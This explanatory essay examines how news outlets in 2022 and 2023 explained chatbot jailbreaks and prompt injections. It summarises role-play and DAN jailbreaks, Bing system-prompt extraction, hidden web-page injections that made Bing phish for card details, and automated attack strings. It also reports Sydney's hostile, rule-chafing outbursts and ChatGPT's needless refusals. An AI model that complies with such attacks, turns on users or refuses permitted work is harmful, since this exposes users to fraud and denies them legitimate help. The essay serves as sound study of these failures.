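# What early news coverage of chatbot jailbreaks taught people about AI alignment, rightly and wrongly

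## What is a jailbreak, and why did chatbots refuse requests in the first place?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request its makers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks became widely known in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and general and trade news outlets wrote about them throughout 2023. They reported that a few sentences of role-play could get a chatbot to break its rules, and variously explained this by saying that the chatbot lacked consciousness, that its training data were bad, or that its programmers had left a bug in it. Some writers thought the chatbot's polite persona hid a truer self, and some thought the flaw could not be fixed. For many readers, this coverage was probably a first lesson in AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

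How good those reasons were depends on what produced the refusals. The press usually wrote of "guardrails", a word that covers three things that work and fail in different ways: habits a model acquires in training, written instructions placed before the conversation, and separate filters.

### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, or parameters. Developers use a training process to adjust these rather than writing them by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". From billions of sentences, the model picks up grammar, many facts, some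 ability to reason, and the biases of the people who wrote the text.

Pretraining alone does not turn a language model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story assignments, which is a sensible continuation if the only aim is to predict text, since assignments often come in lists. If asked how to pick a lock, a model with only pretraining might give a locksmith's advice or list more questions about locks. It would refuse about as often as refusals appear in similar text on the web.

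Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, called the next-word objective "misaligned" with the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely. They corrected for it in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
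3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that high-scoring kinds of answer became more likely.

This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To train InstructGPT, the researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The main training runs took under 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Even so, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

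InstructGPT, however, mostly did not refuse. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed the user's instruction even when harm could result. In early 2022, it would most likely have answered a question about lock-picking. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. They knowingly allowed this, arguing that whether an output is harmful depends on its use and that toxic text can be useful as training data. They planned to teach later versions to refuse.

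OpenAI (2022), in the post that introduced ChatGPT, described training it by the same method, except that human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The company had also tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but warned that it would sometimes answer harmful ones. OpenAI gave its reviewers guidelines such as "do not complete requests for illegal content". Nobody could list every forbidden question in advance, so the reviewers rated answers to a range of examples and the model generalised from the ratings. OpenAI said the process was more like training a dog than ordinary programming. This later training, which teaches a model to be helpful and also to refuse some requests, is called safety training.

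### Instructions and filters around the model

Some products added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and usually hides from the user. The best-known early example came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology. In February 2023, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to print its instructions, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. The instructions were plain English sentences, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported. They gave the chatbot the internal code name Sydney and told it to keep that name secret and to respectfully decline requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people.

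So some of Bing's refusals may have come from a written rule in its system prompt. But a system prompt is only more text at the top of the document that the model continues, and it works to the extent that training has made the model follow instructions.

A classifier is a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that OpenAI built to detect sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. ChatGPT launched with a filter of this sort, the Moderation API, to warn about or block certain kinds of content. OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text.

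Developers have since built on this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure matters less. OpenAI now also publishes the rules it trains its models to follow. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect those rules, as one would expect when a company teaches rules by example.

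### A question about locks

The Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, asked ChatGPT how to pick a lock. It declined, beginning "As an AI language model, I cannot provide instructions", on the ground that lock-picking is illegal. (Picking one's own lock is legal in most places, so the reason was a poor one.)

Safety training is by far the most likely source of that refusal. Lock-picking is not among the kinds of content that Markov and colleagues named, and a filter of that type stops or flags messages rather than writing polite explanations. The wording also suggests training, because the refusal opened with the model's reminder that it was a language model. OpenAI had noted at launch that the model overused this phrase, among others, and traced the habit to flaws in the training.

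Another prompt used role-play. It came from Jailbreak Chat, a website where the student Alex Albert collected jailbreak prompts, and it told the chatbot to play an evil confidant before asking how to pick a lock. This time the chatbot cheerfully explained, in character, which tools to use and how. The model had learned this in pretraining, and refusal training had not removed the knowledge. After that training, the model tended to decline requests similar to those reviewers had marked down, but a scene between two villains was apparently not similar enough. The same prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, a newer model that OpenAI said had stronger restrictions on what it would answer. Metz does not report how OpenAI strengthened them.

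The order of the messages also mattered. In *A new AI game*, posted on 4 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described a game in which the player asks the chatbot outright for ideas for crimes, receives a refusal, and then has to persuade it to answer. One approach he suggested was fiction. He required the direct request first because it made the game significantly harder. The model processes the whole conversation each time it writes, so an early refusal or concession becomes part of the text it is continuing. Willison found that once the chatbot started to comply, which could happen after some persuasion, he could simply ask for more.

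### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison had seen people call this "jailbreaking", and he distinguished it from prompt injection. He had coined that term three months earlier, in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could give GPT-3 new instructions that made it drop the ones it was supposed to follow. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained that the name came from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Like prompt injection, it gets a system to treat a stranger's text as instructions. A visitor types database commands into a form, and the site's software runs them.

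Suppose a company builds a tool that summarises customers' emails. The software pastes each email below the company's instruction, and the model receives both as one piece of text. If the email contains a sentence ordering the model to do something else, the model may do that instead. Willison attributed this weakness to "gluing trusted and untrusted prompts together". The player in the crimes game had to get around what OpenAI had taught the model through human feedback, since there was no such combination of prompts to exploit.

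A jailbreaker gets what he asked for, against the developer's policy, whereas in a prompt injection the person using the chatbot may be the victim. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, added false details about himself to his web page in white text on a white background, which a bot would read but a casual visitor would not see. He told Metz that a day or two later, Bing's chatbot listed Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a well-known thought experiment, among his friends. The chatbot did this after reading the doctored page, though no one had asked it for anything forbidden.

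Official definitions now make much the same distinction. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. It defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, and calls it indirect when the attacker plants the text in material the model will read. The two categories overlap somewhat. Liu, a Bing user, got the chatbot to disclose something its instructions told it to keep secret, which fits both definitions fairly well, though Ars Technica called it prompt injection. Willison (2024) was still complaining that people said "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking".

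### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both need someone trying to make the system go wrong, but chatbots also go wrong in ordinary use. InstructGPT made up facts and sometimes wrote sexual or violent text that nobody had asked for. When OpenAI invited the public to report ChatGPT's faults, it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". The hostile conversations that made Sydney notorious in February 2023 alarmed people largely because nobody seemed to have been trying to provoke them.

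Alignment involves more than refusing dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues broke the goal into being helpful, honest and harmless. Refusing a dangerous request is part of being harmless. A model that refused every such request but made up medical advice would still be badly aligned, and so would one that refused too much. In February 2023 OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't. Riedl, for example, needed a jailbreak to get a prediction about a college basketball tournament.

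The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. This matters for jailbreaks, in which the model does something the user wants but the developer does not. OpenAI mostly meant to align InstructGPT with the user's intentions. It admitted that in practice it had aligned the model to the preferences of a few dozen contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

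Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A red-teamer may type exactly what a jailbreaker types, but for a different purpose and usually with the developer's consent. In 2023, OpenAI left the distinction rather unclear. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". But the company also told Metz that it would warn or suspend users who kept trying to get forbidden content from its models, and might ban them.

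### Where the word came from

People first used "jailbreak" for phones, when iPhone owners found ways to remove Apple's restrictions on which apps they could run. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed chatbot jailbreakers in an older tradition, going back to hobbyists who began manipulating the telephone network in the 1950s to make free calls.

Jailbreaking ChatGPT differs from unlocking a finished device that a customer has bought and has a fair claim to open. The user doesn't own the model, which runs on the company's computers. Apart from the outside filter, there is also no separate lock to remove, because the same parameters produce both the refusal and the forbidden answer. A jailbreak doesn't change those parameters, so the next user who makes the same request plainly gets the usual refusal. OpenAI's repairs were also different from fixing a lock. According to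 a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, the company had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping that ChatGPT would learn to ignore them.

Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and a person with a copy can train it further until it stops refusing requests. This is closer to jailbreaking an iPhone, because the user has the machine and the change lasts. NIST lists it separately, as "fine-tuning circumvention". The jailbreaks that filled the news in 2022 and 2023 were conversations with chatbots running on somebody else's computers.

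## What did news outlets report in 2022 and 2023, and what causes did they give?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within ten days several outlets had reported that it would break its rules if people asked in the right way. Coverage first focused on racism in AI. In February 2023 it turned to a rogue character called DAN and a search engine that told a newspaper columnist it loved him, and by the summer it was mostly about computer security. Reporters also gave different causes over time, partly because they were asking different people.

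### The choice of articles

The main source of the articles discussed below is entry 420 of the AI Incident Database, *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*. It lists 11 reports about ChatGPT, seven from 2022 and four from 2023. Nine are news or magazine pieces, and the other two are a tweet and a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk and other topics.

Starting from an existing list limits cherry-picking, but this one has gaps. It leans towards stories about bias and omits Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the security stories of spring 2023 and the automated attacks of July 2023. This section fills those gaps with articles from other general and trade outlets. All are in English, and most were chosen because someone in them offers a cause.

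This sample is not random, so counting the explanations in it cannot establish how common each one was in the press as a whole. The sample probably also overstates how often reporters explained the causes, because short items about funny screenshots were unlikely to be included.

### December 2022: bias and bombs

Much of the early coverage began with a Twitter thread. On 4 December 2022, Steven Piantadosi, who runs a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, posted the results of asking ChatGPT for short computer programs that judged people. One was supposed to decide whether someone would make a good scientist based on their race and gender. The programs ChatGPT wrote sorted people by race, sex or nationality. Some readers suspected that he had left out an earlier part of the conversation, but he replied that there was nothing beyond the prompt he had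 shown (@spiantado, 2022).

Within days, Piantadosi had spoken to three outlets. In The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022), he explained that asking for a table or a program often worked where an ordinary request did not. ChatGPT refused a plain request for a racist joke. In *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (2022), Bloomberg's Davey Alba reported that OpenAI had since changed ChatGPT to decline the question about scientists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that users click "thumbs down" on such answers. Piantadosi thought users were the wrong people to do this work.

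The Intercept also ran its own trials. Its reporter asked ChatGPT for code that would score air travellers as security risks and pick out houses of worship for surveillance. ChatGPT sometimes refused sternly, on the grounds that such a program would be discriminatory, but wrote it after repeated requests.

In *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem*, written for the New Statesman, Vock (2022) asked ChatGPT for a racist story and got a polite refusal. He then told it that it was a writer for a racist magazine, and it produced a six-paragraph article. In *ChatGPT bot tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, say developers* (2022), Pierguido Iezzi, who heads an Italian cybersecurity firm, told The Times that he had got ChatGPT to invent a copy of itself without ethical limits and to pass on the copy's answers. He said this had worked for a question about bombs, though he would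 not explain exactly how.

Users were also compiling their own methods. The LessWrong post *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) noted that people had broken the safeguards in less than a day. When its author tried the known methods, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, some had already stopped working.

Bias remained the main subject into the new year. Insider's *ChatGPT could be used for good, but like many other AI models* (2023) compared ChatGPT to older systems with similar faults, including a recruitment tool that Amazon had dropped because it discriminated against women. On 1 February the legal site Lawfare published *It Was Smart for an AI*, in which Gaumond and Wittes (2023) described asking ChatGPT repeatedly for a sexist song and at first getting feminist anthems instead. ChatGPT partly complied on the seventh prompt. By the next morning the same approach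 had stopped working, though other requests later produced much worse material. They also found that ChatGPT's caution could distort history. When Gaumond asked who had travelled on a German driver's trains in 1942, it suggested troops and civilians and never mentioned Jews.

### DAN, from Reddit to the evening news cycle

The best-known jailbreak came from a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker. In December 2022 he posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI exempt from the usual rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the post rose to the top of the forum for ChatGPT users but got little notice elsewhere. Within days, ChatGPT was refusing questions even when playing DAN. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole, so they reworded the prompt until it worked again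 and numbered the new versions.

On 4 February, a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a threat. DAN began with 35 tokens, lost four for every refusal, and would cease to exist when they ran out. Users had no way to carry out this threat. A tweet about it on 5 February got almost 7,300 likes within a day, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*. CNBC followed on 6 February with a story whose headline was about making the AI break its rules "or die". Vice published its story later that week, by which time Reddit users had posted a DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM.

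Two newsrooms tested DAN, with mixed results. In CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules, or*, DAN praised Donald Trump after ChatGPT had declined to, and wrote a violent haiku. It refused when CNBC asked for more violence, and CNBC concluded that the jailbreak worked "sporadically at best". Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but, as DAN, declined a request to use the worst word it knew.

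*Hackers are learning to exploit chatbot 'personalities'* (2026), a Stepback newsletter by the technology reporter Robert Hart, called hacking the first chatbots "a laughably simple affair". That was roughly true in the first days after ChatGPT's release, but by February 2023 jailbreaking took more effort.

The people who wrote the jailbreaks had various reasons. Walker wanted to see how strict the restrictions were. SessionGloomy told Inverse that jailbreaking was almost a hobby. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked the political biases he saw in ChatGPT and wanted to expose them. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* treated DAN as entertainment and expected OpenAI to stop it with an update.

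### Bing's instructions and the Sydney conversations

Microsoft announced its new Bing on 7 February, while DAN 5.0 was still spreading. A day later, the student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer, so the chatbot probably hadn't invented it. By Friday Liu's first prompt no longer worked, but Ars Technica reported that he soon found another way to get the instructions.

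Within a week, the leaked code name, Sydney, had become associated with the chatbot's strange behavior as well as its instructions. When von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it called him a threat to its security and privacy, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in The Day as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. GBH (2023) recounted that, in a conversation with Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its errors, insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler.

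The most famous conversation took place on the evening of 14 February and lasted two hours. Roose (2023) published an account of it, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, in The New York Times with a transcript. Early on, he asked the chatbot whether it would like to change any of its rules, and it said no. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that they repress. He suggested that the chatbot's shadow self, if it had one, might wish to see images or change its rules, and asked it to answer without filtering itself. It wrote a long list of wishes that included both, as well as being free and being alive.

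When Roose pressed further, the chatbot described some extreme acts. An error notice then replaced the message, apparently because a safety filter had removed it. After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice about rakes and then wrote about love again.

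Fortune (2023) reported that The New York Times had put the exchange on its front page and that Sydney had unsettled some users even before the new Bing came out. On the day the column appeared, Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*, reported that OpenAI had admitted ChatGPT had faults too and had promised to work on the biases.

People provoked Sydney to different degrees. Roose admitted deliberately pushing the chatbot out of its "comfort zone". Von Hagen had asked an ordinary question, though only days after extracting the chatbot's instructions. Microsoft told the Associated Press that users could prompt or provoke the chatbot into an unintended tone (*Is Bing too belligerent?*, Arab News, 2023). The company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why it had declared its love. He thought the length of the conversation might have contributed,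 and said Microsoft might try limiting how long conversations could run. A spokesman added that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

In March, after the news had moved on, McGregor (2023) compared the exchange in the transcript to improvised theatre in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*. McGregor founded the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, which catalogued this coverage, and he had appeared in the coverage himself a few weeks earlier, when Insider quoted him on biased data. Another piece in the database's core list, Vice's *I Coaxed ChatGPT Into a Deeply Unsettling BDSM Relationship* (2023), described in the first person how the writer led ChatGPT into sexual role-play that OpenAI prohibited. The writer found the experience as unnerving as Roose had found his.

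### Hobbyists and security researchers in spring 2023

By April, reporters were covering the community of people who wrote jailbreaks. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz profiled Alex Albert, whose Jailbreak Chat site let visitors vote prompts up or down and whose newsletter had several thousand subscribers. WIRED's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started* also included Albert but focused on Alex Polyakov, a security researcher who broke GPT-4 in a couple of hours. Polyakov then developed a single jailbreak that worked on GPT-4, Bing, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. WIRED reported that people had made about a dozen versions of DAN by then, and that newer jailbreaks combined several characters, translation between languages and bits of code.

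MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (3 April 2023) ranked jailbreaking below the danger of companies connecting chatbots to email and the web, where strangers could plant instructions. The security researcher Kai Greshake hid a prompt on a web page and visited the page with Bing's chatbot open in the browser. The chatbot began posing as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get his credit card details. This was prompt injection, not jailbreaking, but the article used the term "prompt injection" while explaining jailbreaking, which probably left few readers with a clear idea of the difference.

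The trade site Tech Monitor tried harder than most outlets to explain why jailbreaks worked. It quoted Vaibhav Kumar, a student at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose method hid a forbidden request inside a programming task. When Kumar tried it again on GPT-4's release in March, it still worked, but the output was somewhat less toxic, which he took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had been working hard. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, was less encouraged. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he cited the lack of any known way to stop jailbreaks as a reason to pause.

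### Automated attacks, July to December 2023

On 27 July, Cade Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had automated jailbreaking. They used openly available models to generate long strings of characters that got the models to answer forbidden requests when added to the end of them. To the researchers' surprise, the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The request itself could stay in plain English, with no character or story around it.

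The researchers had warned the companies, which blocked the particular strings in the paper. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, then sent WIRED's reporter new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands more. WIRED's article, *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, added in its headline that nobody knew how to stop it. Popular Science covered much the same story for a general audience in *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT*.

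On 29 December, Dela Cruz (2023) reported in *Researchers Use AI Chatbot to Produce Prompts That Can 'Jailbreak' Other Bots* that computer scientists at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had used a chatbot to write jailbreaks for other chatbots. A week later, Digital Trends (2024) reported the team's claim that the method, called Masterkey, succeeded three times as often as ordinary prompts and should keep working after companies patched their products.

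### The causes on offer

The table paraphrases the main explanations in these articles and shows who gave them. Entries in the last column are in the same order as the explanations.

| Article | Date | Event | Explanation offered | Who offered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | Dec 2022 | Biased answers | Racism and sexism in the training text; choices by engineers and companies | Reporter; academic |
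| Alba, Bloomberg | Dec 2022 | Biased answers | Statistical associations among words | Academic |
| *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* | Dec 2022 | Early jailbreaks | Indirect wording gives the AI "plausible deniability" | Forum user |
| The Intercept | 8 Dec 2022 | Biased code | Prejudice in the training text; company priorities | Reporter; academic |
| Vock, New Statesman | 9 Dec 2022 | Racist article | Bias in the training text; crude keyword filters | Academic; reporter |
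| The Times | Dec 2022 | Bomb instructions | An alter ego with no ethical filter | Security executive |
| Insider | Early 2023 | Biased answers | Biased data, imperfect filters and a field dominated by white men; company choices | Reporter; AI ethicists |
| Gaumond and Wittes, Lawfare | 1 Feb 2023 | Their own tests | AI systems are not very smart | The authors |
| CNBC | 6 Feb 2023 | DAN 5.0 | The threat scares DAN; programming that DAN suspends for a time | Jailbreaker; reporter |
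| Futurism | Feb 2023 | DAN | A hole that an update would plug | Reporter |
| The Washington Post | Feb 2023 | DAN | A people-pleasing program; word prediction without thought; safeguards tacked on afterwards | Reporter; academic; Liu |
| Ars Technica | Feb 2023 | Bing's instructions | The model continues the whole conversation as one document | Reporter |
| Roose, New York Times | 16 Feb 2023 | Sydney | Science fiction in the training text, or his own questions; a very long chat | Reporter; company |
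| The Day, from The Washington Post | Feb 2023 | Sydney | Autocomplete with no moral compass; online conversations in the training text | Academic; AI ethicist |
| MIT Technology Review | 3 Apr 2023 | Security risks | The ability to follow instructions | Reporter |
| Rachel Metz, Bloomberg | 8 Apr 2023 | Hobbyists | Little beyond restrictions that clever wording can sidestep | Reporter |
| Tech Monitor | Spring 2023 | Jailbreaks generally | A thin outer layer over an unruly model; a conflict between being helpful and being harmless | AI policy researcher; jailbreaker |
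| Cade Metz, New York Times | 27 July 2023 | Automated attacks | Brittle defences | Outside researcher |
| WIRED | Aug 2023 | Automated attacks | A weakness of machine learning in general; similar training text across models | Reporter; academic |
| Digital Trends | 5 Jan 2024 | Masterkey | Chatbots learn and adapt easily | Academic |

In these articles, the explanation tended to depend on the expertise of the person quoted. In December, reporters called people who studied bias, who talked about training text and corporate priorities. In February, they quoted jailbreakers, who talked about characters and fear. In later stories, security researchers and computer scientists described a general weakness in the technology.

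OpenAI knew the most about how it had trained ChatGPT but explained little. It declined to comment on DAN to Vice or The Washington Post and did not respond to The Daily Beast. By summer, its spokeswoman was telling reporters that the company was making its models more robust against attacks, but this did not explain why the attacks worked.

### Several causes in one article

Many articles offered more than one explanation. A reader could have found at least six in Vice's article on DAN, for example.

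The reporter called role-play the key to getting past ChatGPT's moderation filters. SessionGloomy said the token game worked through "fear". The reporter also described the chatbot as merely a tool that predicts the next word, and suggested that OpenAI had responded to DAN by adding filters. The article said the harmful answers showed that the training data were full of human bias. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that safety measures applied after a model has learned from such data are inherently limited.

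Some of these explanations are compatible. A program that predicts words could learn prejudice from its data and express it while playing a role. It is harder to reconcile the idea that the chatbot acted out of fear with the idea that it is a mere tool, although SessionGloomy had put "fear" in quotation marks. The article did not rank the explanations, and they suggest different fixes. A reader who remembered the filters would expect better filters to help, while one who remembered Jernite would want different training data, which he said would cost much more.

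### A test for explanations

A good explanation has to account for why a chatbot refuses the plain request but answers the reworded one. Reporters repeatedly encountered this contrast. Vock, for example, got a refusal and then an article from the same chatbot, apparently within a short time. The model's parameters were presumably the same for both requests. A fact that is equally true in both cases, such as that ChatGPT runs on computer chips, cannot explain the difference by itself, though it might be part of an explanation that also includes what the new wording changed.

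A single success does not prove that rewording a request worked, because a chatbot's answers to the same request can vary by chance. The Intercept's reporter repeated a request and got both a refusal and the code. Trying each wording several times would give better evidence. The Sydney conversations need a slightly different comparison, because much of what alarmed people was not an answer to a forbidden request. An explanation of Roose's conversation should account for why the chatbot said early on that it was content with its rules and later that it was tired of them.

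A good explanation must also let us predict which remedies work. News outlets reported many proposed remedies, including Altman's thumbs-down button, cleaner training data, shorter conversations and retraining on known attacks. Each makes sense under some explanations of the cause but not others. For example, if crude keyword lists were the problem, longer lists should help considerably, even against requests nobody has tried before.

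OpenAI seems to have stopped the first DAN prompt within days, Microsoft stopped Liu's first prompt about as quickly, and the companies blocked the strings in the Carnegie Mellon paper. In all three cases, people soon found others that worked. Almost any explanation of jailbreaks predicts that a company can block a prompt it has already seen, so new prompts are a harder test. A good explanation should also show what it would take to stop those.

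## Did jailbreaks work because chatbots are not conscious and do not understand?

To explain why ChatGPT had given in to DAN 5.0's empty threat, The Washington Post quoted Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said that "these models aren't thinking". He said they do "a very, very complex lookup of words" to find the most likely next one. In Lawfare, Gaumond and Wittes wrote that ChatGPT was "not human or sentient" and that AI systems "are not very smart", so the only question left was how easily people could trick them. In the story about Sydney that The Day reprinted, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called Bing's chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" and said it didn't "really have a clue what it's saying".

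These remarks mix three claims: that a chatbot has no conscious experience, that it does not understand what it reads and writes, and that it only predicts the next word. One of these can be true while another is false. A system might understand a request without experiencing anything, and a program might need to understand a good deal to predict text well.

Jailbreaks are not explained by the claims, as stated, that chatbots are not conscious, do not understand, or only predict words, because each claim is as true when the chatbot refuses as when it complies. If ChatGPT lacked consciousness while playing DAN, it also lacked it a minute earlier, when it turned down the same question. It was predicting words both when it refused and when it answered.

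The lack of consciousness doesn't suggest a remedy either. Nobody knows how to make a chatbot conscious, and there is little reason to think it would help, because conscious people fall for tricks too. In an experiment Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, nurses more often followed improper medical orders when a caller claimed to be a physician. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of persuasion in chatbots, cites the experiment as a classic case of deference to authority.

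The Washington Post's version of the next-word explanation was better than the bare claim because it included what the jailbreaker had changed. The reporter reasoned that a death threat in the prompt called for a plausible reply to a death threat, "which was to act afraid and comply". But defiance is also a plausible reply, and CNBC had found that DAN 5.0 worked only sporadically. The explanation fits both outcomes, so we can't use it to predict which one will occur.

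Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced one jailbreak through a model's internal computations. The attack got the model to begin giving dangerous instructions "without realizing it", and pressure to follow the rules of grammar and syntax then kept it going. So in at least one jailbreak, the model's habit of continuing a text fluently was part of the cause.

The same researchers also found evidence that fine-tuning had given the model a general representation of harmful requests, built from narrower ones it had learned in pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with Ceze's description of a "lookup". "It predicts the next word" describes the model's output at each step but not how much computation goes into choosing it.

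### Readers who thought Sydney was suffering

The experts can fairly reply that they were often answering a different question, which was whether chatbots are sentient. By mid-February 2023, some people had concluded that Sydney was. Document Journal, a culture magazine, described a movement to #FreeSydney after Microsoft restricted the chatbot. It quoted a Reddit user who accused others of inventing "sadistic scenarios" to see how Bing would react. To counter this view, it also quoted Chloe Xiang of Vice, who had called chatbots "fancy autocomplete programs" and "really, really dumb".

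The point was useful to those readers. Sydney had written "I feel scared", but it had learned from huge numbers of online conversations in which people write such things, so the sentence was poor evidence of fear. Marcus was discussing outbursts like this, not jailbreaks. Ceze was discussing a jailbreak in which the chatbot had seemed to fear for its life, and he was right to warn readers against taking that at face value. Gaumond and Wittes are harder to defend, because they offered the systems' lack of intelligence as the reason people could trick them.

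Weak evidence that a chatbot has feelings doesn't prove that it has none. Another Reddit user quoted in Document Journal argued that since nobody understands the roots of consciousness, nobody can "close the door" on Bing having some. Whether any machine is conscious remains an open question, but we can explain jailbreaks without answering it. The experiments below measure what information a model uses and how its answers change, and their results would be the same whether or not the model experiences anything.

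### Does the model register the harm?

"It does not understand" can also be a narrower, better claim. The model may recognise a plain request as harmful but miss the harm when somebody rewords it. Researchers can look for that difference.

A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model understood the danger. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, has an AI judge rate each response on whether it showed awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withheld the help. A model can refuse without showing any awareness of the hazard, which the study calls "blind" refusal, or name the hazard and help anyway, which it calls "informed compliance". If jailbreaks worked only because models misunderstood, informed compliance should be very rare.

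These ratings cover only what a model writes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined models' internal states. A model's internal state is the long list of numbers it computes at each word or piece of a word as it reads a prompt. The researchers compared the state at the end of the user's request with the state at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that come before the model's reply. They chose these two points because the models refused harmful requests much less often when the markers were missing.

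Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so to separate harm from refusal, the researchers collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the model's internal states grouped by harm, with the states for harmful requests it was about to answer resembling those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

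The researchers then subtracted the model's average state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones. This gave them a harmfulness "direction" that they could add to the model's state as it read. They extracted a refusal direction in a similar way. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical. They told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. It normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

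A reader on LessWrong questioned what this showed, since declining to answer is not the same as answering "No". Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by bringing out words that mean refusal. If so, the unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model still judged the cake harmless. In their companion test with a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No". The tests do show that the two directions push the answer opposite ways, so they cannot be the same.

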